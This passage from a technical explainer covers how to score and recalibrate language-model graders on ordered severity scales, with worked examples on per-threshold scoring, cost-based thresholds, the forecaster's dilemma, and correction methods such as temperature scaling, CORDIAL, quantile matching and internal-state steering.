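Agreement measures can hide the same fault. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports weighted kappas of 0.88 to 0.97 for three model graders on a seven-level severity scale, although all three graded every top-level case two levels too low. There were only three such cases, too few to lower kappa much or to estimate how often this happens.

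### Scoring and weighting each cut

The simplest remedy is to report the score and the skill at each cut. In the example below, 700 of 1,000 records have no harm, 200 have minor harm, 80 have serious harm and 20 have catastrophic harm. A grader called Blind does well at the lower cuts but no better than predicting the base rates at the top one. Another, Alert, is slightly worse than Blind at the lowest cut and much better at the top.

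| | None/minor | Minor/serious | Serious/catastrophic | RPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecast | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.0196 | 0.3196 | 0% |
| Blind | 0.1000 | 0.0600 | 0.0196 | 0.1796 | 44% |
| Alert | 0.1200 | 0.0600 | 0.0080 | 0.1880 | 41% |

Blind has the better RPS, but its skill at the top cut is 0%, compared with 59% for Alert. Most people who grade harm would care more about the top cut.

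Checking a grader at one threshold gives little evidence about its accuracy at the others. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity grades for 100 counselling dialogues, from 1 to 5, with two experts' verdicts of "harmful" or "not harmful". When grades of 2 or higher counted as harmful, the model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that randomly shuffling the model's verdicts among the dialogues would still have produced roughly 64% to 80% agreement. The comparison uses only the lowest threshold, so it can't show whether the model can tell a 4 from a 5.

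A team that needs one number can weight the cuts:

weighted RPS = Σ *w*ₖ(*P*ₖ − *O*ₖ)².

In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) recommend weights that reflect how serious errors are at each threshold. They developed their framework for weather warnings, where equal weights rarely expose a system that fails only at the highest levels. If seriousness is hard to estimate, they suggest a weight of 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of past cases above the threshold. The uncertainty at a threshold is *r*(1 − *r*), so multiplying it by this weight gives 1 − *r*, which is close to 1 at every threshold that few cases exceed.

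The weights in the example are 3.33, 10 and 50.

| | None/minor | Minor/serious | Serious/catastrophic | Weighted RPS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate forecast | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.58 | 0% |
| Blind | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.91 | 26% |
| Alert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 46% |

The ranking has reversed, so anyone who chose the weights after seeing the results could also choose the winner. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) repeats an earlier rule that evaluators must specify the scoring function "ex ante" (beforehand). Taggart and colleagues also fix the frequencies in advance, taking them from a set past period, because if the weights came from the test set, a forecaster would not know the penalty for an error until all the outcomes were in.

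Weighting also magnifies noise. With Apollo Research's records, the top cut would have a weight of about 65. A grader that never gave level 10 any probability would have a weighted score of 1 at that cut, with a standard error of about 0.15 because only 45 records contribute. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) found in simulations that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the better forecast than tests based on ordinary scores. Weights make a score reflect what the user cares about, but a precise result at the top cut still requires more records of severe cases.

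### Choosing a threshold from its costs

If a team acts at only one cut, it can measure what the grader's probabilities are worth in money. Suppose reviewing a record costs *C*, and missing a severe record costs *L*. If the probability that a record is severe is *p*, leaving it unreviewed has an expected cost of *pL*. Review is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

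This is the cost-loss model. It assumes that the review always prevents the loss.

Suppose a review costs $20 and missing a severe record costs $500, so a record is worth reviewing when its chance of being severe is above 4%. Of 1,000 records, 20 are severe. A calibrated grader gives 200 records an 8% chance of being severe, and 16 of them are. It gives the other 800 a 0.5% chance, and four of them are. A second grader sorts the records into the same two groups but understates the risk, giving the first group a 3% chance and the second 0.1%.

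| Policy | Records reviewed | Severe records missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 20 | $10,000 |
| Use the calibrated grader | 200 | 4 | $6,000 |
| Use the understating grader | 0 | 20 | $10,000 |
| Perfect knowledge | 20 | 0 | $400 |

Meteorologists express such savings as potential economic value, which is the saving over the better fixed policy divided by the saving from perfect knowledge. According to ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, the value can't exceed 1, and a user with a value below 0 should follow the fixed policy instead. The calibrated grader's value is $4,000/$9,600, or 0.42, and the understating grader's is 0.

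Neither grader would flag anything if it returned only its most likely verdict, because no record has a probability above one half. Both would then be 98% accurate.

The understating grader still sorts the records well, so a team with labelled records could lower its threshold to 1% and get the full benefit. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, advises users to choose the threshold from past performance and apply it to new cases. The benefit may be smaller on new cases if conditions have changed or the past sample was small.

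The Brier score barely reflects how useful the calibrated grader is. The calibrated grader's skill at this cut is only 5%, compared with 2% for the understating grader. The score averages over many thresholds, most of which are irrelevant to someone whose threshold is near 4%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that covers only a plausible range of thresholds, for users who know only roughly how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

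To calculate it, we move any probability outside the range to the nearer end. We then take each record's Brier score and subtract the lowest score the range allows for its outcome. Over thresholds from 1% to 10%, the calibrated grader's skill is 27% and the understating grader's is 12%. We should fix both the range and the weights before the test.

#### Misses and false alarms

An average penalty may not show whether a system misses too much or warns too often. Taggart and colleagues compared two sets of next-day rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, Australia, with warnings for heavy rain (over 50 mm) and very heavy rain (over 100 mm). A miss carried three times the penalty of a false alarm, which corresponds to a warning threshold of 25%, and the upper level had four times the weight of the lower one. The table gives total penalties calculated from their counts for 78,713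 forecasts.

| | Automated forecast | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Very heavy rain warned of correctly | 27 of 114 | 65 of 114 |
| All warnings of very heavy rain | 48 | 219 |
| Penalty for misses | 483.0 | 280.5 |
| Penalty for false alarms | 72.3 | 286.8 |
| Total penalty | 555.3 | 567.3 |

The totals are too close to show which system is better. But the automated forecasts understated the risk and missed most of the very heavy rain, while the official ones overstated it and gave many more false alarms. Similar totals can result from opposite errors, so a team comparing severity graders should report the penalties for misses and false alarms separately.

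Taggart and colleagues also caution against some popular scores that give large rewards for rare events. With two categories, a forecaster can maximise the score that Taggart and colleagues discuss most by issuing a warning whenever the probability exceeds the event's base rate. For an event that occurs 1% of the time, that means issuing a warning at any probability above 1%, however harmful false alarms are.

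### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging graders only by whether they predicted serious incidents rewards exaggeration. Suppose 100 records look alike and ten of them prove severe. A calibrated grader gives each record a 10% chance of being severe, while one that exaggerates gives each a 90% chance. The grader that exaggerates looks better if only the ten severe records are counted.

| Grader | Brier score, all 100 records | Brier score, the 10 severe records |
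|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Alarmist | 0.73 | 0.01 |

The alarmist grader looks excellent on the severe records because the comparison leaves out its 90 false alarms. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a skilful forecaster looks worse than an alarmist if the public pays attention only after disasters.

The demonstration used 10,000 simulated observations. One forecaster knew the true distribution each time, another always gave the overall distribution, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to the true forecast. The table gives their continuous ranked probability scores. The last column scores every observation, but only at thresholds above the level that 5% of observations exceed.

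| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% only | High thresholds, all observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has the best score on the highest observations but by far the worst in the other two columns. Lerch and colleagues found that the dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When the true forecast is very precise, the extremist loses even on the extreme cases.

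Giving severe records extra weight, instead of discarding the others, creates a milder version of the same problem. If the true probability of a severe outcome is *q* and severe records count *w* times as much as the rest, the forecast with the best expected score is

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.1 and *w* = 10, that is 53%. The weighted RPS avoids this because it assigns its weights to the cuts. The weight at the top cut applies to every record, so a grader that overstates the chance of catastrophe gets a worse score whenever none occurs.

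Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) describe another proper score for severe events in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*. It uses only cases above a threshold and measures how well the forecast predicted their severity, given that they were above it. But it doesn't measure how well the forecast predicted the probability of crossing the threshold, so a grader could score well while giving nearly every dangerous record a tiny chance of being dangerous. Allen and colleagues recommend weighting the thresholds instead, which tests both.

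Sorting records by their reference grades can mislead even when nobody is exaggerating. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even calibrated forecasts of extreme events look too mild if we examine only the cases where an extreme event occurred. The honest grader is calibrated, yet it gave every severe record a 90% chance of not being severe. Grouping records by the grader's stated probability, as a reliability diagram does, avoids this bias. The share of severe records that a grader catches is still useful if its false alarms are reported too.

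### A medical scale with the costs built in

Some rubrics define their levels in a way that makes some grading errors more serious than others. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) sets out a scale for the harm a chatbot's medical answer could do if a patient acted on it, from 0 (no potential for harm) to 5 (life-threatening). The rubric covers six kinds of risky language, including treatment instructions, doses, and statements about how urgently to seek care.

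The urgency scale deliberately scores missed emergencies as more severe than unnecessary hospital visits because they do more harm. Telling someone with a mild symptom to seek emergency care counts as a 3, while reassuring someone with signs of a stroke counts as a 5. A team that adds extra weight for missed emergencies could therefore count the same harm twice.

Three models graded 1,200 answers to real patients' questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 for doses but 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for mentions of high-risk medicines. For the last two, the models disagreed about whether the risky language was present as well as how severe it was. Doshi had not yet compared the grades with clinicians' ratings, so these figures measure only how much the models agreed with one another.

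An answer's overall grade is its highest grade for any of the six kinds of language. This rule prevents five low grades from hiding one dangerous instruction, but it also means that one mistakenly high grade can raise the overall grade. Suppose an answer deserves a 1 for all six, and each grade independently has a 10% chance of being a 3 by mistake. The overall grade will then be a 3 in 47% of cases. Agreement on the overall grade was 0.48, so the overall grade should be checked separately against the reference grades.

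### What a severity rating means to different raters

The people whose ratings are behind a reference grade may also use the scale differently from one another. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The raters came from groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Trained raters also followed written guidelines to label each image safe or unsafe.

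The researchers tested whether a group's higher ratings separated unsafe images from safe ones overall, and whether every step up the scale meant an image was more likely to be unsafe. The first can be true without the second. For example, the trained raters might call 10% of a group's 0s unsafe, 40% of its 1s, 2s and 3s, and 80% of its 4s. The group's ratings would then separate the images fairly well, but the trained raters would be no more likely to call a 3 unsafe than a 1.

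Groups of East Asian and Latinx raters came closest to this pattern. They separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups, but their higher ratings were the least consistent sign that trained raters considered an image unsafe. Two common measures, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) and the area under the ROC curve, mostly reflected the overall separation and did not reveal the problem with the individual steps.

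The result depended on which ratings served as the reference. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other groups' ratings instead of the trained raters' labels, groups of Black raters matched the reference least on both properties. They suggest that a crowd's collective judgement may not reflect how historically marginalised groups perceive harm. They warn against using their measures to exclude any group, because a low result may indicate a different view of harm rather than careless rating.

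A mixed panel's 3 may not mean the same level of harm throughout the test set. Scoring the grader at each cut separately for each group of raters would show whose judgement its probabilities match. We can also apply the same step-by-step test to the grader by grouping the records by its grade and calculating the share of each group that has a severe reference grade. If that share does not rise from 6 to 7, moving the review threshold from 7 to 6 would add records at least as likely to be severe as those graded 7, which the team already reviews.

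## Can a badly calibrated grader be corrected?

Recalibration adjusts a grader's outputs using a rule fitted on labelled items, without changing the grader itself. Suppose a grader gave 40 answers a 3, and people gave those same answers four 2s, ten 3s, twenty 4s and six 5s. The simplest rule replaces every later 3 with the probabilities 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.15 for scores 1 to 5. This corrects the grader's strictness and replaces a plain 3, which implies complete certainty, with a realistic spread.

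*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) learns a linear mapping of this kind from a model's labels to human ones. In its example, models and human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the models mostly used the highest levels while the human raters did not. A full lookup table for five levels has 20 free numbers to fit, and there are few examples to fit them with for a level the grader rarely gives. Other methods fit fewer numbers or use the grader's whole distribution.

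### The standard corrections

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one fitted number *T*. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With *T* = 2, the distribution 0.001, 0.004, 0.020, 0.950 and 0.025 becomes 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.71 and 0.12. The grader is less certain, but level 4 is still the most likely, as it would be at any temperature.

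**Platt scaling** corrects the probability at one cut. It multiplies the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by one fitted number and adds another, so it can shift probabilities as well as soften them. **Isotonic regression** also corrects one cut at a time, and it can fit any rising curve. But if we fit the cuts separately, the results can contradict each other. For example, corrected probabilities of 0.30 for "2 or lower" and 0.25 for "3 or lower" would give level 3 a probability of −0.05.

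**Ordinal regression** avoids this by fitting all the cuts together:

ln(*P*ₖ / (1 − *P*ₖ)) = θₖ − *x*.

Here *x* is a weighted sum of the grader's logits. Raising *x* by 1 lowers the log-odds of every cumulative probability by 1, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.27 and one of 0.88 becomes 0.73. The cumulative probabilities always stay in order because the thresholds θₖ rise with *k*.

**Dirichlet calibration** lets the grader's probability for any level affect the corrected probability of any other. It multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities by a fitted table of weights, adds a fitted constant for each level and applies the softmax. It can learn that a 3 from this grader usually means a 4, but it ignores the order of the levels. It also has to fit *K*(*K* + 1) numbers for a scale with *K* levels, which is 30 for five levels and 110 for ten. **Vector scaling** is a simpler related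 method that fits only one weight and one constant per level.

### Why a confidence setting can't fix a bias

Teams use graders to avoid collecting labels, so a correction that needs hundreds of them may be of little use. CORDIAL, a method that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, fits five numbers chosen to match the ways graders tend to go wrong on ordered scales.

They first show why one number is too few. A common one-number correction trusts the grader to a degree β and otherwise falls back on the base rates:

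corrected probability = β × (grader's probability) + (1 − β) × (base rate).

Suppose the grader is certain of a 3 whenever the right grade is 4, and the base rate of 4 is 35%. At β = 0.9, the formula gives level 4 a probability of 0.035. Lowering β to 0 raises this to 0.35, the highest the formula can give, but that amounts to ignoring the grader, even though a 3 from this grader always means the right grade is 4. Temperature scaling fails too, because it can't make 4 more likely than 3.

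#### The five parameters

| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Softens the grader's distribution at the start |
| Gain *s* | Stretches the scale if the grader uses too little of it, or squeezes it if the grader exaggerates |
| Offset *d* | Moves every grade up or down by the same amount |
| Concentration κ | Sets how tightly the corrected probabilities cluster |
| Strength ρ | Sets how much the result counts against the base rates |

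The method moves a grade *y* to the position *c* = *sy* + *d*, where *s* is the gain and *d* is the offset. This position need not be a whole number. Each level *z* then gets a weight of exp(−κ(*z* − *c*)²), where κ is the concentration, so levels closer to *c* get more weight. The method rescales the weights to sum to 1 and mixes the result with the base rates. In the example below, the grader is certain of a 3, the gain is 1, the offset is 0.8, the concentration is 1 and the strength is 0.9.

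| Level | Grader | After moving and spreading | Base rate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.299 | 0.25 | 0.294 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.544 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.25 | 0.146 |

When the grader's distribution covers several levels, the method does this for each level and averages the results, using the grader's probabilities as weights. Another version moves only the mean of the distribution, so the corrected distribution always has a single peak. The full method combines four variants of this correction with temperature scaling, vector scaling and ordinal regression, and weights each by how well it predicts labels left out of the fitting.

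Five parameters are few enough to average over many plausible values instead of using only the best fit. Averaging lowered the log loss (the average log score) by up to 0.134 with ten or fewer labels, and made no difference with 100 or more.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the five-parameter correction can't reverse two grades. If one distribution is higher than another at every cut, it stays at least as high after correction. Vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration lack this guarantee. When fitted on 20 labels, each noticeably reversed some pair of adjacent grades in at least 45% of fits, compared with at most 10% for CORDIAL.

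#### What 20 labels achieved

The tests asked the model to infer star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews in three product categories, and sentiment on a seven-level scale from transcripts of video clips. The main model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave its most likely level an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96, but that level was right for 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the clips. The table gives the log loss on new items for one review category and the clips.

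| Correction | Music reviews, 20 labels | Music reviews, 200 labels | Clips, 20 labels | Clips, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.693 | 0.544 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Combination of three simple corrections | 0.519 | 0.426 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

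A forecast with no information, which gives all seven levels the same probability, would have a log loss of 1.946 on the clips. The uncorrected model was far worse than that, and Dirichlet calibration with 20 labels was still slightly worse. CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and label budget, with budgets ranging from 5 to 100 labels.

CORDIAL is only modestly better than the next best method, the combination of simple corrections. With 20 labels, its RPS was better by 0.008 to 0.017, or about a hundredth of a level, and its accuracy was the same. Temperature scaling alone accounted for 75% to 95% of CORDIAL's reduction in log loss, depending on the dataset. A team with 20 labels would benefit from softening its grader's probabilities with any of these methods, but CORDIAL would save it some labelling, since the combination needed 28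 to 54 labels to match CORDIAL's results with 20.

More flexible methods do better once there are enough labels. With *n* labels, each fitted parameter adds roughly 1/(2*n*) to the expected log loss, so a method with more parameters has to fit the errors better to make up for it. On the software reviews, Dirichlet calibration has 25 more parameters than CORDIAL, which has five, and with unlimited data its log loss would be about 0.042 lower. The two methods should therefore break even near 25/(2 × 0.042) ≈ 300 labels. In the experiment, Dirichlet calibration first had a clear lead at 500 labels on that dataset, and at 500 to 2,000 on the others.

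Putting the same 20 to 100 labelled items in the prompt as examples was much less effective. The model's accuracy was often similar to CORDIAL's, but its log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high, so the examples did little to reduce its overconfidence.

An offset can also account for how strict an individual rater is. When eleven or more earlier texts by the same reviewer or speaker were available, shifting the predictions by an amount fitted to that person lowered the log loss by a further 0.04 to 0.10. All these results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters that inferred ratings and sentiment, which is easier than judging an answer's quality against a rubric.

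### Matching the overall frequencies

Quantile matching changes the grader's grades until each level is about as common as it is among human grades. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to put scores from different tests on one scale. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, November 2026) applied it to language-model graders. The rule converts each grade to the human grade with the same *F*, the share of items at or below that grade. The example shows a strict grader.

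| Grader's grade | Grader's share at or below it | People's share at or below it | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |

The grader gave a 2 or lower to 40% of the answers, and people gave a 3 or lower to 40%, so the correction turns the grader's 2 into a 3.

#### A grader that is always wrong

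This calculation does not depend on which answer received which grade. Shuffling the human grades among the answers would produce the same rule, so a good match between the frequencies is not evidence of calibration.

Suppose 50 of 100 answers are good and 50 are bad, and a grader calls every good answer bad and every bad answer good. It uses each label as often as the human graders do, so quantile matching changes nothing. On this two-level scale, its RPS is 1, the worst possible, while the base-rate forecast scores 0.25. Isotonic regression, which uses pairs of grader and human labels, would give every answer a 50% chance of being good, so it would also score 0.25. Dirichlet calibration could reverse the verdicts and score nearly 0.

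Real graders are rarely this bad, and matching frequencies often brings individual grades closer to the human ones. Subasic and colleagues collected 62,621 judgements from four models on five datasets, each with a five-level scale, and compared 17 corrections. The table gives medians across datasets and models. The earth mover's distance measures how far the overall frequencies of the corrected grades are from those of the human grades.

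| Correction | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Average of the most similar labelled grades | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching reduced the absolute error by 31% and the distance between the grader's and the human grade frequencies by 28%. Isotonic regression reduced the error by 26% but moved the grader's frequencies about 9% farther from the human ones, because its corrected grades are averages and don't reproduce the spread of the human grades. Quantile matching is therefore better for counting how many answers deserve a 5, but estimating a probability for each answer requires a method fitted to pairs of grader and human grades for the same answers.

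The median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 before and after correction. A rule that never reverses two grades can merge levels, as it did with 4 and 5 in the example, but it can't put the answers in a better order.

The researchers also extended quantile matching to whole distributions. Their rule moves each level to its new position, along with the probability the grader gave it. If 3 moves to 4, a grader that was 95% certain of a 3 becomes at least 95% certain of a 4, so an overconfident grader stays overconfident. They evaluated the results with the same three measures, none of which is a proper score for a distribution.

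The number of labels mattered less than the choice of task. For methods fitted once to all available labels, ten times as many labels reduced the average error by only 4.3%. For methods that update after each label or small batch, stopping at 200 labels typically left the error 5% to 6% above its lowest point, and stopping at 100 left it about 9% above. But on BiGGen Bench each item has its own rubric, and a single correction can't fix a grader that is too strict under one rubric and too generous under another. No method got its error as low there as was typical on other tasks.

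### Why remapping can't improve resolution

A one-to-one remapping replaces each of the grader's distributions with a different new one. The same items still share a forecast, so the observed frequencies in each group and the resolution don't change. Converting Bold's forecasts into Modest's removed all the miscalibration and left the resolution at 0.1464. A rule that merges forecasts can lower the resolution but not raise it. This is why the corrected grades in Lyu and Thompson's study had almost no bias but explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings.

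A more complex rule has the same limit if its only input is the grader's distribution. NAPHA, a method by Steindl and colleagues (2026), corrects a grader's distribution to match that of human raters. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, NAPHA sorts items into three groups by how spread out the grader's distribution is and trains a small neural network for each group. Two answers with identical distributions still get identical corrections, even if people would grade one of them much higher.

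#### Using the model's internal state

Human-Residual Steering, which Lyu and colleagues published in October 2026, can separate such answers because it also uses the model's internal state. This state is a long list of numbers that represents the text the model has read, and each layer of the model updates it. The method works as follows.

1. The model reads the item, and a small trained component takes the internal state after one layer, together with the original logits for the grades.
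2. The component calculates a few coefficients for that item, usually eight.
3. It multiplies eight learned directions by these coefficients and adds the result to the internal state.
4. The remaining layers run as usual and produce a new distribution over the grades.

Steering raised Qwen2.5 7B's average rank correlation with the mean human rating from 0.449 to 0.579 across 11 sets of ratings on ordered scales. The best of the other methods that left the model unchanged reached 0.474. Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by the method of *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, training small additions to every layer. This reached 0.630 in one run, so the model could have learned to rank the items better than it did with steering. Steering had an advantage over the simpler methods because it used the whole training set of up to 14,190 labelled items, while they had at most 1,500 each.

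The RPS gives a less dramatic picture. The averages below come from the results that Lyu and colleagues report for the 11 sets.

| Correction | Mean RPS against individual raters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.995 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.708 |
| NAPHA, given probabilities | 0.635 |
| NAPHA, given log probabilities | 0.503 |
| Linear mapping from the single grade | 0.502 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.480 |
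| Human-Residual Steering | 0.454 |

Dirichlet calibration achieved about 95% of the improvement without access to the internal state. Even the linear mapping, which needs only the most likely grade, came close. Part of this improvement may come from learning the base rates, because on two of the four summary criteria about 85% of the ratings were 5. The comparison included no base-rate forecast, so it doesn't show how well base rates alone would do. NAPHA's results are weak evidence about the published method, which uses probabilities that a model states in words, because Lyu and colleagues had no code for it and used token probabilities instead.

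#### Does the training loss matter?

Lyu and colleagues trained the component once with the RPS and once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which is the log score averaged over the raters. Training with the RPS brought the distributions closer to the human ones. The average Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.389 to 0.370, and the RPS version was closer in 39 of 42 comparisons across four models.

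The gain in RPS itself was only 0.002, and on one set of dialogue ratings the version trained with cross-entropy was clearly better, at 0.610 against 0.645. The choice of loss mattered far less than whether the grader was corrected at all. A gain as small as 0.002 is unsurprising because both losses are strictly proper, so with plenty of data they are minimized by the same distribution.

Correction also made some good forecasts worse. Lyu and colleagues examined the quarter of items in one dataset on which the original grader had the best RPS, and the trained methods gave a worse RPS on 71% to 84% of them. Much of this is unavoidable, because a grader that is certain and right has an RPS of 0, and any correction that adds justified doubt will raise it.

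#### Other sources of information

Teams without access to a model's internal state can ask it for more than one number. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, requires quotations as evidence, and fits a correction to the results by quantile matching. On student essays graded by GPT-4o mini, plain overall grades had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.458. The same correction raised this to 0.541, while the corrected checklist reached 0.708. On summaries, however, the checklist did worse than the corrected plain grades with 100 labels (0.339 against 0.374) and only slightly better with 200.

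*SAJA* (2026) similarly combines several rubric scores from one call, which raised the rank correlation on summaries from 0.60 to 0.74. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) uses regression models that take the grader's written explanation as well as its score.

More graders can help too, including bad ones. Li (2026) proves in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that an extra grader can never worsen the best achievable Brier or log score, because an ideal correction could give it no weight. On yes-or-no questions, a grader that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since the correction can reverse its verdicts. The proof assumes that we know how reliable each grader is and that their errors are independent. In practice, we have to estimate reliability from labels, and models often make the same mistakes.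 Still, on four sets of answer pairs, a calibrated panel of all the graders had a lower log loss than a calibrated panel of the five most accurate.

### Does a correction work on another task?

A correction learned on one task may be wrong for another. Lyu and colleagues fitted corrections on one of seven rating tasks and applied them to the others. The table gives the mean RPS.

| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on the same task |
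|---|---|---|
| None | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.732 | 0.489 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| Fine-tuning with small additions to every layer | 0.786 | 0.450 |

All three corrections did better than no correction on a new task, but none came close to its performance on its original task. The simplest correction transferred best, even though it was the worst of the three on the original task.

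In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026), Afrin and Shihab studied the same problem for probabilities that an answer is correct. They tested 13 graders on eight kinds of task, from arithmetic to summarising, and made 1,176 transfers from one task to another. The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment, where the graders' uncorrected Brier score averaged 0.414.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
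|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on one other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all the other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new task improved the forecasts more than any correction brought from elsewhere. But even with the best correction, these small models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. A high temperature pushes every probability towards 50%, which may explain most of the improvement.

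Reusing a correction fitted on another task was riskier for stronger graders. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the score in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.232 to 0.284 with a correction from another task, but improved to 0.180 with one fitted on 16 labels from the new task. Each transfer had only 24 test items, so these averages are more reliable than any single result.

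Comparing the share of correct answers on the two tasks does not reliably reveal a bad transfer. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation (0.25) between the difference in these shares and the harm done by Platt scaling, and it dropped to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They also give an example in which the check fails completely. A grader gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. These probabilities are right on the old task, but on the new one the answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those given 75% are correct 25% of the time. Every probability on the new task is therefore off by 50 percentage points. Comparing overall frequencies misses this error, as it does for the two-level grader that is always wrong, because half the answers are correct and the grader's average probability is 50% on both tasks.

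They also derived a statistical test that can show when a correction transferred from another task is bad. With 1,024 labels from each task, the test detected only 13% of bad corrections. Labels from a new task are therefore better used to fit a correction for that task, with some held back to test it.

A correction can improve a grader's score and still lead to worse decisions, because it changes which cases pass a fixed threshold. Afrin and Shihab simulated a team that accepts a grader's judgement when its stated probability is at least 50% and otherwise pays for a review. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks moved many probabilities below the threshold, so the team accepted 37% of cases instead of 74%, and its average cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that recalibrates its grader has to choose its threshold again, using the corrected probabilities and the costs of its own errors.
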